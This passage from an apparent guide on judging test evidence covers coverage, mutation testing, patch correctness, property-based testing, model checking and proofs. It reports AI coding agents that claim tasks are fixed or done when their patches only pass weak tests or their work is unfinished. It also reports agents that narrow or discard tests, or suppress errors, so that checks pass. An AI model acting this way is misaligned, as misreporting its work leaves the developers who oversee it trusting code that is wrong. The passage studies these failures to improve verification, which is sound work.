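Tests can also run code without checking what it does. To measure this, Rahman and colleagues took each branch outcome that the tests covered in eleven Java projects, forced the program to take the opposite branch, and reran the tests that had covered the original outcome. For 5,999 of the 32,944 covered outcomes (18.2 percent), no test failed. Of the 2,609 methods with full branch coverage, 867 (33.2 percent) contained at least one such outcome.

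One of these methods builds a text description of a command-line option. The tests covered all eight of its branch outcomes, but the researchers could reverse seven of them without any test failing. The tests checked only that the description existed and that it began with the right words.

The researchers examined 22 of the reversals. In eight, the change had no effect on the relevant result, for example because it only affected whether the program wrote a log entry. In eleven, the tests needed a different input to reveal the change. Two called for a stricter check of a visible result, and the last was a quirk of the measurement. An agent trying to improve a fully covered test suite may therefore gain more from new inputs than from extra checks on the old ones.

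### Mutation testing

This experiment is a form of mutation testing, which measures a test suite by planting faults:

1. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change. Each copy is a mutant.
2. It runs the test suite on every mutant.
3. If a test fails, the suite has "killed" that mutant. Otherwise the mutant survives.
4. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills.

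In `valid_timeout`, changing `or` to `and` creates a mutant that rejects a timeout of 30 seconds with debug mode off, so the first test kills it. Changing `<` to `<=` creates a mutant that survives all three tests. This mutant happens to be the correct version of the line, but its survival still shows the developer that none of the tests checks the value 60, where the two versions differ.

A high mutation score is stronger evidence than high coverage, because the tests have to fail when the code is changed as well as run it. But mutation tools normally change existing code, so they create no mutant for the missing lower limit. The score also depends on the tests having the right expected answers. If the agent adds a test asserting that the function rejects 60 seconds, the test passes, kills the `<=` mutant and raises the score, even though the function should accept 60 seconds.

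Some mutants survive because they behave exactly like the original program. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) gives the example of a loop that counts up by one and stops when the counter equals 10. A mutant that stops when the counter is at least 10 does the same thing, so no test can kill it. No algorithm can recognise every such mutant, and people checking by hand make mistakes. A mutation score below 100 percent may therefore reflect gaps in the tests, mutants of this kind or both.

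### How well the scores predict fault detection

Inozemtseva and Holmes tested whether test suites with higher coverage catch more faults. They drew 31,000 random sets of tests from the suites of five large Java programs and compared each set's coverage with its ability to detect mutants, which are copies of a program with a small fault inserted. Sets with higher coverage detected more mutants, but largely because they contained more tests. Among sets of equal size, the correlation was only low to moderate. For Joda Time, a date and time library, it fell from at least 0.80 (1 is a perfect correlation) to about zero when set size was held constant. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted detection no better than simple ones. The researchers concluded that coverage helps find undertested code but is a poor target.

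The evidence on AI-written tests is more mixed. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, collected 101,123 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods that had each once contained a known bug. When the models saw the corrected code, those with higher average branch coverage detected more of the real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86, and the correlation was the same for mutation scores. Within the tests of any single model, however, coverage was only weakly related to bug detection, with correlations typically below 0.2. Coverage can help in choosing between models, although this finding rests on only 13 model settings, but it is weak evidence that an agent's latest test suite is better than its previous one.

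When the models saw the buggy code instead, coverage predicted bug detection poorly in every comparison. Mutation testing couldn't be used because it requires a passing suite, and any test that exposes the bug fails. An agent that writes tests for its own new code is in the same situation if the code has a bug.

Zhao and colleagues use a Java method that compares two pieces of text to show how such tests go wrong. The method should return true for "abc" and "abc" even if the program stores them as different types of object, but the buggy version returned false. A model given the correct code wrote a test that expected true, but when given the buggy code, it wrote a test that expected false. The second test executes the faulty line, raises coverage and passes, and it would fail only if somebody fixed the bug.

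Coverage figures for AI-written tests are often too uniform to be informative. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), most working suites had line coverage close to 100 percent, and the correlation between coverage and mutation score was 0.11. A weak correlation is expected when one measure hardly varies, but near-perfect coverage still barely distinguishes strong suites from weak ones. A large number of tests is no better as evidence, since suites with more tests had somewhat lower mutation scores on average.

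Recent agents still leave large gaps when they write tests from a specification. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) had six agents write complete test suites for 165 command-line programs without seeing the code, then measured how many planted faults the suites caught. Each fault broke one requirement in the specification, and a reference suite caught all of them. Claude Opus 5's suites caught the most, at 55.5 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra's at 50.1 percent. These two agents' individual tests were mostly sound, since about 95 percent passed on the correct program. When the same agents implemented programs from these specifications, their code passed about 92 percent of the reference tests, so a poor understanding of the requirements doesn't explain the gaps.

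The generated suites often tested the main functions but left out edge cases and combinations of inputs. One program had to accept several files, and a mutant ignored the second. GPT-5.6 Sol's suite missed this because it supplied only one file. Another mutant generated a script for the wrong command shell. Opus 5 tested that feature but checked only that the script was long and mentioned the program's commands, which was also true of the wrong script. The planted faults may not resemble programmers' real mistakes, so these scores do not measure the share of real bugs the suites would catch.

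### A test that passes for the wrong reason

Even a test with the right expected answer can pass while the requested operation is broken. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, found an example in Django, a Python framework for websites. Programs often hold output in memory and send it on in batches, and flushing sends it immediately. Django's output wrapper had a `flush()` operation that did not reach the underlying output, and the task was to make it work. The official test does the following:

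1. It writes "Working...".
2. It calls `flush()`.
3. It writes "OK".
4. It checks that the underlying output has received a flush.

The coding model Qwen3-Coder-30B changed `write()` so that every write also triggered a flush, but it left `flush()` ineffective. The test passed because the two writes produced the event it checks for. The patch also passed every other official check that Gao had selected, and the agent reported the issue as fixed.

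Gao exposed the fault by clearing the record of flushes after a write and then calling `flush()`, which added no flush to the record. The patch also introduced a bug that made writes to outputs without flush support cause an error.

The official test was a poor check of `flush()` even on correct code. Another model, Devstral, fixed `flush()` properly, but its patch got the same test results as the faulty one. When Gao removed the call to `flush()` from the test, the correct patch still passed, apparently because Python flushes an output when it disposes of the wrapper. A test of `flush()` itself has to confirm that the flush happened during the call.

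In another of Gao's cases, a wider test run would have caught the error. Two models changed how the testing tool pytest retrieves a recorded warning, so that it accepted only an exact type and no longer its subtypes. Both patches passed the two tests that the agents had to run, and both agents reported success, but a case in the project's existing tests failed. Each example concerns a single issue, so neither shows how common such errors are.

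### How many passing patches are wrong

Researchers in automated program repair call a patch "plausible" if it passes a given set of tests, and "correct" only if it meets the underlying requirement (Wu, Feng and colleagues, *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, 2026). Benchmarks for coding agents usually count plausible patches as solved tasks.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real repository tasks, to find out how many patches that passed the original tests were wrong. They ran the new tests on 11,041 such patches from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8 percent), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

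One task required Django to hand a database password to another program, which accepts passwords only as text. The original test tried only text passwords, so 25 patches passed even though they lacked a conversion step and would fail on a password stored as a number. Coverage can't reveal this kind of omission. The researchers also examined 100 rejected patches and classed 35 as incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed edge conditions. Another 47 contained more basic logic errors.

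The experiment can also be used to compare tests written for coverage with tests written to catch planted faults. A first batch of new tests exposed wrong patches in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests aimed at unexecuted lines raised this to 198. The researchers then had a language model write subtly wrong patches and added tests to reject them, which raised the number to 251.

In 53 tasks, the new tests were too strict because they required details of the reference solution that a correct patch might not share. The researchers corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8 percent, and excluding the 53 tasks would lower the figure to 15.2 percent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that an earlier project, UTBoost, had found 345 wrongly accepted patches in the wider SWE-bench collection. UTBoost's tests reject only 105 of the 11,041 patches, so the measured error rate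 depends heavily on how thorough the tests are. *Decided or Open?* (2026) points out that a patch that passes the added tests may still be wrong, so a leaderboard that counts every such patch as solved may credit agents with tasks they did not solve.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate in a different set of patches, using a stricter standard of evidence. The study covered 1,854 distinct patches that a small model wrote and that passed their tests. A patch counted as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that worked both before the change and in the reference solution. By this rule, 26.1 percent were wrong and another 37.3 percent were undetermined. The rule misses fixes that are merely incomplete, which would make the figure too low. But when two of the researchers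 reviewed 15 of the patches counted as wrong, one agreed with the verdict on 10 and the other on 12.

The same audit found that in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks, at least one test could reject a reasonable fix, for example because it required the exact wording of an error message that the task never specified. A failed test therefore disproves a claim of success only if the result it requires follows from the developer's request. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that underspecified issues can also lead agents to write incorrect patches that pass all the developers' tests.

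Passing tests is much stronger evidence of correctness when the tests were designed to catch wrong solutions. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took 216 patches to programming-contest problems that had passed the benchmark's tests and submitted them to the contest site's full hidden test suite. Four of them (1.85 percent) failed. Wu and colleagues caution against pooling rates like these, because they come from different kinds of patches and different rules for judging them. Contest problems are also short and usually define which inputs are valid, whereas the tests in most repositories were written by developers checking their own fix.

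## Property-based testing: sampling inputs for a counterexample

An ordinary test checks a program on inputs chosen by hand, so it tends to miss the cases nobody thought of. A property-based test states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and software then generates random inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. The rule is a universal claim and a failing input is a counterexample, so the method suits a claim like "all edge cases are handled" better than a list of examples or a coverage figure does. The technique goes back to QuickCheck, a Haskell tool from 2000. Python programmers mostly use the Hypothesis library for it.

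### The parts of a property-based test

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, describe a property-based test as an approximation of the claim "for every valid input x, P(x, f(x))", where f is the program and P is the property. A generator draws the inputs, and an oracle, usually one or more assertions in the test, checks whether each output f(x) is acceptable. When the oracle rejects an output, the library shrinks the input by trying simpler versions and keeping the simplest one that still fails.

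The function below is a quicksort. It picks one element of a list as a pivot, then sorts the smaller and larger elements separately, but it loses any other elements equal to the pivot. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces property-based testing with a function that has the same fault.

```python
def quicksort(xs):
    if not xs:
        return []
    pivot = xs[0]
    smaller = [x for x in xs[1:] if x < pivot]
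    larger = [x for x in xs[1:] if x > pivot]
    return quicksort(smaller) + [pivot] + quicksort(larger)

@given(lists(integers()))
def test_quicksort(xs):
    ys = quicksort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)
```

The line that begins with `@given` sets the generator, which draws lists of integers. The first assertion checks that no element of the output is larger than the next. The second checks that the output is a permutation of the input, with the same values occurring the same number of times. A run might go as follows:

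1. The generator draws `[7, 2, 7]`.
2. The function takes the first 7 as its pivot, puts 2 among the smaller elements, loses the second 7 and returns `[2, 7]`.
3. The order check passes, because 2 is less than 7.
4. The permutation check fails, because 7 occurs twice in the input and once in the output.
5. Hypothesis shrinks the list. `[0, 0]` still fails, while `[0]` and the empty list pass, so it reports `[0, 0]`.

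Without the permutation check, the test would never fail, because the elements that remain are always in order. A function that always returned an empty list would also pass.

This mistake is easy to make. Naziri and colleagues give an example test that checks only the order, and point out that a quicksort that drops elements would pass it. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues give a similar test without that warning in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*. The test on the front page of the Hypothesis documentation also checks that the input and output contain the same set of values, but a set ignores repeats. A quicksort that drops only repeated values would pass all three tests on lists of integers.

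For integers, the order and permutation checks together allow only one output for each input, so they specify sorting completely. Few functions have a complete specification this short. One alternative is to compare the program with a slower version that is easier to get right. Hypothesis' *Testing performance optimizations* compares a merge sort that loses leftover elements with a simple bubble sort, and Hypothesis again shrinks the failing input to `[0, 0]`. Naziri and colleagues sampled 500 property-based tests written by an AI agent. About 41 percent compared the output with a second run or another implementation, and most of the others checked a condition on a single run.

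### What a clean run supports

Suppose a fraction p of the inputs the generator produces would make the test fail. Each draw misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. If a fault affects 1 percent of generated inputs, 100 draws miss it 37 percent of the time and 200 draws miss it 13 percent of the time. Catching it with at least 95 percent probability takes 299 draws, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 0.05.

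A developer looking at a clean run doesn't know p, but can work out which values of p the run makes implausible:

1. Find the failure rate at which n draws would all pass only 5 percent of the time, by setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

The statistical rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate after n draws without a failure.

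| Draws without a failure | Chance of missing a 1% fault | Chance of missing a 0.1% fault | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 3% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | Almost zero | 0.005% | 0.03% |

The 95 percent describes how reliable the method is. If the true failure rate were 3 percent, about one in 20 runs of 100 draws would still find no failures. The 95 percent is not the probability that the program is correct, which also depends on how likely the program was to contain a fault before testing. Because 3/n never reaches zero, the universal claim remains "not refuted so far" however many draws pass.

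Very small domains are an exception. According to Hypothesis, a test that draws integers from 0 to 19 runs 20 times and stops, because no untried values remain. If the function's result depends only on its input, a passing run establishes the property for those 20 values. The library's record of what it has tried is "good, but not perfect", so a plain loop over all 20 values is more reliable.

How strong a claim a default Hypothesis run supports depends on how many inputs it draws, and two papers from 2026 report different defaults. Naziri and colleagues give 100, and Jing and colleagues give 200. Hypothesis' *API Reference* and *Configuring test settings* both give 100. The higher figure may come from an older version, since *Notes on Hypothesis performance tuning* (2015), a blog post by the library's creator, gives the default as 200. The discrepancy doesn't affect Jing and colleagues'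 results, because their instructions for property-based testing explicitly set the number to 200. But an agent that relies on the default and assumes it is 200 would believe its test has a 13 percent chance of missing a fault that 1 percent of inputs trigger, when the chance is actually 37 percent.

The default number of examples suits tests that developers run repeatedly. For a one-off test, the Hypothesis reference calls tens of thousands of examples reasonable. It also reports that the library found new bugs in SymPy, a symbolic mathematics package, only after several million examples.

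Rerunning a test doesn't always add evidence. Many projects rerun their tests on a server after each change, and there Hypothesis by default draws the same inputs every time until someone edits the test or updates Hypothesis or Python. Fifty clean runs of a 100-input test on such a server cover only 100 inputs. They support an upper bound of 3 percent on the failure rate, while 5,000 independent draws would support 0.06 percent.

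### What the bound leaves out

The rule of three puts an upper limit on the share of failures among the inputs that a particular generator produces. Two generators can cover the same domain and give very different results. Suppose one generator fills lists with ten integers, each drawn evenly from all 64-bit values. About one such list in 400 quadrillion contains a repeated value, so the test would practically never expose the faulty quicksort. If another generator draws ten integers from 0 to 9, more than 99.9 percent of its lists contain a repeat, and the test would almost certainly fail on the first list. A user sorting a list of people's ages is much closer to the second case.

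Hypothesis is designed to find faults quickly, so its inputs are neither uniformly distributed nor realistic. Hypothesis' *Domain and distribution* explains that the library favours the ends of a range, tries constants from the source code, and copies parts of earlier inputs to produce repeated values. These techniques make it much better at finding the quicksort fault than uniform sampling would be, but they also mean that the draws are not fully independent, so the formula is only a rough guide for Hypothesis. A 3 percent bound on the failure rate for its inputs is not a bound on how often real users will see a failure.

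The bound applies only to inputs that the generator can produce. If a test of the quicksort drew only lists without repeats, it would miss the fault even after a million draws. Hypothesis therefore recommends using the most general generator for which the property should hold, and advises against limiting the size or variety of inputs unless the test becomes too slow.

A test can also exclude inputs after drawing them. Naziri and colleagues describe a test of the database PostgreSQL that generates queries and discards any that the server rejects. This prevents badly formed queries from failing the test, but the test also can't detect a server that rejects a valid query. In another case, an agent testing a function in the machine-learning library PyTorch found a failure when the function had no dimensions to rearrange. The agent reported the failure, but its final test no longer generated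 such calls, so anyone who ran only that test would have missed the problem.

A weak oracle has the same effect as a narrow generator. Because p counts only inputs that make the test fail, p is zero for the faulty quicksort if the test checks only order, even though the function gives wrong answers.

### How many planted bugs agents find

PBT-Bench measures how well AI agents write property-based tests. Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 real Python libraries, grouped into 100 problems. Each bug violated the library's documentation but was missed by the library's own tests. An agent received the faulty library and its documentation, then wrote a file of tests. It got credit for a bug if at least one test failed on the faulty library and passed once the researchers had repaired only that bug.

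The researchers used two prompts. In the guided prompt, they told agents to use Hypothesis, suggested kinds of properties and asked for tests of everything in the documentation. In the open prompt, they asked for a test that fails because of a bug, but also said there might be several bugs and told agents to cover as many as possible. No agent used Hypothesis under the open prompt, so the results from that prompt come from tests with hand-picked inputs. The table shows five of the nine models tested.

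| Model | Guided: recall | Guided: problems with every bug found | Open: recall | Open: problems with every bug found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.4% | 67.0% | 76.7% | 43.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 61.8% | 39.3% | 11.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 78.0% | 56.0% | 53.5% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.0% | 38.7% | 64.2% | 35.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 42.1% | 21.0% | 50.1% | 20.7% |

Recall with the guided prompt ranged from 42.1 to 83.4 percent. Even the best model missed at least one bug in a third of the problems.

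Opus 4.8's results changed most between the prompts. With the open prompt, it found at least one bug in 97 percent of the problems but usually stopped there, after writing a median of two tests, compared with eight for Sonnet 4.6. If it had reported finding all the bugs, rather than at least one, it would have been wrong about seven times in eight. A shorter version of the guided prompt, without the suggested properties, raised its recall about as much as the full version did. Jing and colleagues think the instruction to cover the whole specification probably caused the improvement, but they could not separate its effect from that of the instruction to use Hypothesis.

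When tests written under the guided prompt missed a bug, the generator had often left out the inputs that trigger it. In a sample of missed bugs, 31 percent were missed because the agent had told Hypothesis to discard the triggering inputs. Sonnet 4.6, for example, required two values to differ when the bug appeared only if they were equal. In another 31 percent, the generator's range didn't include the triggering values. One of DeepSeek V3.2's tests, for example, generated text without the control characters that the bug affected. All of these tests could have run for days without finding the bug.

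The benchmark doesn't measure how many bugs such tests would catch in ordinary code. The researchers removed problems in which both Sonnet 4.6 and another model, GLM 5.1, found every bug, which made the remaining set harder, but they kept only bugs that a suitable property-based test could find. Newer models are also available.

The benchmark also does not settle whether random inputs catch more bugs than good examples. DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with the open prompt. In the small study by Tanaka and colleagues, AI-written property tests and AI-written example tests each caught 11 of 16 edge-case bugs. Together they caught 13, because each kind found two that the other missed.

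*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) found a clearer advantage for property tests. A model wrote tests for small functions from a short request, without seeing the code. Property tests caught 28 of 30 faulty versions, while example tests written with instructions to cover invalid inputs and edge cases caught 18. But example tests based on a full list of each function's rules caught all 30, so knowing what the function should do helped at least as much as trying random inputs.

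### Counterexamples and false alarms in real software

A failing property test refutes the claim only if the input is valid and the program was supposed to have the property. Hypothesis's front-page sorting test can fail on a correct sort because its inputs can include the floating-point value NaN ("not a number"). Any order comparison with NaN is false, so a list that holds NaN and another number fails the order check no matter how the function arranges it. Someone has to decide whether NaN is a valid input before treating the failure as a counterexample.

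In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, two of 15 sets of property tests rejected a correct program that converts Roman numerals. Both sets required the program to refuse "IIII", but the specification ruled out only invalid characters.

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues measured how often such failures are real bugs. Their agent read a Python module, wrote properties that the code or its documentation claimed to have, tested them, and re-examined each failure before reporting it. Using Claude Opus 4.1, the agent produced 984 bug reports on 100 popular packages. The researchers removed the 20 percent of reports that a model had scored lowest, then reviewed 50 of the rest. They judged 56 percent of these to be valid bugs (95 percent confidence interval, 42 to 70 percent) and 32 percent to be worth reporting to the developers.

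One of the valid reports concerned NumPy, a widely used numerical library. A function that samples from a probability distribution sometimes returned negative numbers, which are impossible under that distribution. The developers accepted a fix. Another report was a false alarm, even though its property looked obvious. The agent had tested that a function for the date of Easter always returns a Sunday, and it found years when it did not. The developers replied that this was intended, because the dates belonged to a different calendar.

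Validity is hard to judge from outside a project. The two reviewers initially agreed on the 50 reports only modestly more often than chance, and they had to discuss their disagreements. Of the 21 reports that scored highest on a later rating scale, 18 were valid, so ranking the reports helps a developer decide which to read first.

Naziri and colleagues used the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten programs that included compilers, databases and the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and JAX. In a sample of 30 failures from one set of tests, only nine exposed real problems. Before reporting bugs, the researchers had a model filter the failures, then read and reproduced each remaining candidate themselves. They reported 180 bugs, of which developers had confirmed 109 and rejected three by the time of the paper. The rest awaited an answer. Other people had independently reported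 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new.

Of the 180 reported bugs, 156 were wrong results with no crash or hang. In the database ArangoDB, for example, a function that replaces one piece of text with another returned null when the original text was empty. A tool that looks only for crashes would have missed this, but the agent's test caught it by comparing the function's output with that of Python's own text replacement.

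Both studies count the bugs that agents found, but neither can measure how many the agents missed. One comparison suggests the number may be large. On two compilers, the agent's property tests found four crashes and a specialised tool called MetaMut found 23, with none in common. The property tests covered only 30 features of each compiler, while MetaMut exercised the whole program. Still, even if every property test had passed, that result would not have revealed any of the 23 crashes MetaMut found.

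### Who chooses the property

An agent that writes both the code and the property can pass its own test if the property is too weak. This can happen by accident, because a case the agent never considered, such as repeated values, will be missing from both.

Evidence about tests in general suggests that the danger is serious. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to software in stages. When an agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the code passed the hidden tests only 52.7 percent of the time. Among attempts at the same stage of the same task, the success rate was 52.9 percent when the agent's tests passed and 47.9 percent when they failed, so the agent's test results did little to predict success. *TDD-Agent* (2026) found that most of its failures were programs that passed the agent's tests but not the project's. In less than a tenth of the failures, the agent had discarded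 a valid test or broken correct code to satisfy a wrong test. Tests that omit cases therefore seem to be a more common cause of failure than tampering.

Having a second agent test the code helps, though it doesn't guarantee good tests. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, planted 46 faults in three services that AI models had written. The original programs were correct, but the building agent's tests missed planted faults that a second agent caught by starting afresh from the specification. Using another company's model for the second agent didn't improve the results further. The second agent occasionally demanded behaviour that the specification didn't require.

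*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that tests were much worse when models wrote them from a specification alone. Depending on the model, the test suites accepted a correct human-written program in only 30 to 56 percent of cases and rejected 13 to 84 percent of wrong ones. Fable 5 had the lowest rejection rate, but that figure is based on just seven projects and is very uncertain. These experiments mostly didn't isolate property-based tests, so the percentages may not apply to them.

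The specification limits what a separate tester can achieve. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs from their list for some tasks, the example tests caught six faulty programs instead of 30. The remaining tests were still accurate, but none checked the missing rules. A second agent that reads the same incomplete request may leave out the same property as the first.

Mutation testing can also measure the strength of a property. In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023), a language model writes the mutants, each of which violates a particular property. For a sort function, one such mutant would drop duplicate values. It would pass a test that checks only the order of the output, which would show the developer that the test needs another assertion. Hypothesis also lets programmers mark an input on which the test should fail, so a test that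 accepts everything produces an error.

Breaking the code deliberately, or reviewing a test after it passes, can expose a test that looks thorough but can't fail. Raghavendra and colleagues replaced the body of an email-processing function with a line that returns zero. GPT-5.4's test still passed because it used messages that the program had already handled, for which zero was the right answer. Maaz and colleagues describe a run in which an agent wrapped a whole property test in code that suppressed every error. The agent noticed this when it reviewed the passing test, removed the wrapper and found a bug.

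A person can read a property in a few seconds, unlike a long list of examples. An agent can therefore state the property and the generator in its report: "I ran the sort on 1,000 generated lists of integers and found no failures. The test checked that each output was in order, but not that it contained the same values as the input. I did not test text or floating-point numbers." A developer who reads the second sentence can ask for a permutation check, which would expose a sort that drops or changes values.

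## Checks that settle a claim for every case

Random testing can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a function takes one 32-bit value and gives a wrong answer for only one of its 4,294,967,296 possible inputs. A test of 100 inputs chosen uniformly at random has about a 2 in 100 million chance of including the bad one. Testing every input is certain to find it.

### Running every input

A test in the source code of the Rust language goes through every 32-bit floating-point number (a common format for numbers with a fractional part) in about an hour. The programmers describe the same test as infeasible for larger types. At that speed, testing every value of a 64-bit type would take about 490,000 years.

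LLVM, a collection of compiler software, has a similar test for its exponential function. The test compares each result with the answer from a high-precision arithmetic library. It covers every input from minus infinity to infinity, but leaves out about 17 million bit patterns that stand for NaN ("not a number"). A clean run therefore establishes a claim about every number but not every 32-bit input.

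Enumeration shows that the function gave the expected answer for each listed input, on the machine and build that ran the test. As with smaller domains, the result must depend only on the input, so enumeration does not settle the claim for a function that also reads a clock or a settings file.

Bruce Dawson, quoted in *There's Only Four Billion Floats—So Test Them All!* (2014), recalls a blog post that advertised fast rounding functions as correct. The function for rounding up gave wrong results for many inputs, including 1.

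### Making the compiler list the cases

Many languages let programmers define a type by listing its possible values. The compiler can then check that the code has a branch for each value, which programmers call exhaustive pattern matching. Suppose a project written in Rust keeps its settings in TOML or JSON files, and an agent adds a third format, YAML:

```rust
enum Format { Toml, Json, Yaml }

fn extension(f: Format) -> &'static str {
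    match f {
        Format::Toml => "toml",
        Format::Json => "json",
    }
}
```

Rust's compiler rejects this function because no branch handles `Yaml`. OCaml's compiler warns by default but still builds the program. TypeScript programmers can get the same check from `never`, a type with no values. In the final branch, they assign the remaining value to a variable of type `never`. The compiler accepts the assignment only if the earlier branches have handled every alternative.

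A catch-all branch defeats the compiler's exhaustiveness check. In Rust, `_ => "json"` matches anything the earlier branches did not, so the function compiles but gives the wrong extension to YAML files and every format added later. An agent can also make the code compile with a catch-all that stops the program, then report that all formats are handled. Deleting the catch-all and rebuilding reveals the missing alternatives.

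A successful build without catch-alls shows that every listed alternative has a branch, but a branch can still be wrong. For example, `Format::Yaml => "json"` compiles. TypeScript also doesn't check types at runtime, so a value read from a file may not be on the list.

### Following every path up to a bound

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols that stand for any input. It can check the earlier function `valid_timeout`, which accepted a timeout if `seconds < 60 or debug` was true. The rule allowed whole numbers from 1 to 60, with no upper limit in debug mode. The check works as follows:

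1. The tool runs the function with the symbols s and d in place of the number of seconds and the debug setting.
2. At the `if` statement, the run splits in two. On one path, s is below 60 or d is true, and the function returns true. On the other path, s is at least 60 and d is false, and the function returns false.
3. On each path, a solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a formula) looks for an s and d that break the rule. It can find s = 0 on the first path, and it finds s = 60 with debug mode off on the second.

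These are the two faults that tests with full coverage missed. Once an agent repairs the condition, the solver finds no counterexample on any path, so the function follows the rule for every whole number.

Loops make this harder because each extra round creates another path. Bounded model checking limits the number of rounds to a chosen bound, k. The function below doubles a waiting time after each failed connection:

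```python
def wait_after(failures):
    wait = 1
    for _ in range(failures):
        wait = wait * 2
    return wait
```

Suppose an agent claims that the wait never exceeds 60 seconds. With k = 5, the tool replaces the loop with five copies of its body and uses a solver to search for a run that breaks the claim. The longest wait in those five copies is 32 seconds, so the solver finds none. With k = 6, it finds a wait of 64 seconds.

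"No counterexample up to bound 5" therefore establishes the claim only for runs with at most five failures. The general claim is still just "not refuted so far". Some tools also check whether the loop can continue past the bound. If it can't, because the rest of the program gives up after five failures, the bounded result covers every run.

Model checkers can also explore a simplified description of a system instead of its code. *Specula* (2026) has AI agents write such descriptions for existing software. It found 62 bugs with Claude Opus 4.8. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 it found 10 of those bugs, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 it found none. Sonnet's descriptions left out more of what the code does, and a check that finds no errors covers only the behaviour in the description. With Haiku, the system often reported the task as done before finishing it.

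### Do small cases reveal most bugs?

The small-scope hypothesis is the idea that most bugs have a small counterexample. Daniel Jackson popularised it with his specification language, Alloy. The faulty quicksort fits the hypothesis. It fails on `[0, 0]`, so trying all seven lists of at most two elements drawn from 0 and 1 exposes the fault. `wait_after` shows that a bound can be just too small.

*Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021) offers some support. A testing tool searched for planted faults using small to very large ranges of inputs, and it did best with a medium range on 23 of 31 programs. But the experiment counted timeouts as missed faults, and larger ranges caused more timeouts. The result is therefore stronger evidence that medium ranges use limited time well than that large inputs reveal nothing new. One program, for tic-tac-toe, had no valid inputs with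 arrays smaller than size nine, so a check limited to smaller arrays would have passed without testing any inputs.

*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) found a related pattern in programs that calculate large arrays of numbers. It checked whether pairs of such programs agreed at each position in the output. Of the 226 bugs it found, 218 showed up at the first position checked. Two others affected about 0.3 and 0.1 percent of positions. A guided search found them after 32 and 1,289 positions respectively, while checking in order had found neither after 668 and 9,083 positions. The hypothesis is a good reason to start with small checks, but it covers only most bugs, and a universal claim requires that there be none.

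### Proving a property from the program's text

Deductive verification can cover inputs of any size and loops of any length. Someone writes a specification, and a tool derives a proof obligation, a logical statement whose truth guarantees that the code meets the specification. Dafny is a programming language with such a tool built in, and Verus adds one to Rust. This Dafny method moves any timeout into the range from 1 to 60:

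```dafny
method Clamp(t: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures 1 <= r <= 60
{
  if t < 1 { r := 1; }
  else if t > 60 { r := 60; }
  else { r := t; }
}
```

The `ensures` line is a postcondition, which states what must be true when the method finishes. The obligation is that, for every integer t:

- if t < 1, then 1 ≤ 1 ≤ 60;
- if t > 60, then 1 ≤ 60 ≤ 60;
- if t is neither, then 1 ≤ t ≤ 60.

Dafny uses a solver called Z3 to search for a value of t that makes any of these lines false. If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", no such value exists and Dafny accepts the method. *GenDB-V* (2026) explains that Verus also translates code and specifications into formulas for Z3.

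For a loop, the author also supplies an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after each round. In `wait_after`, the wait starts at 1 second or more, and doubling it keeps it there. The wait is therefore at least 1 second after any number of failures, so the check doesn't need a bound on that number.

Lean is a language for both programs and proofs. The author writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. In an example from *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to write the function that creates accounts in a banking program, then prove that for every ledger and every account not yet in it, creating the account gives it a balance of zero.

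A proof shows that the code meets its specification for every input the specification allows. A method that always returned 1 would also meet the specification of `Clamp`. Adding `ensures 1 <= t <= 60 ==> r == t` would rule this out, but the method could still turn a timeout of 0 into 60.

### How often agents succeed

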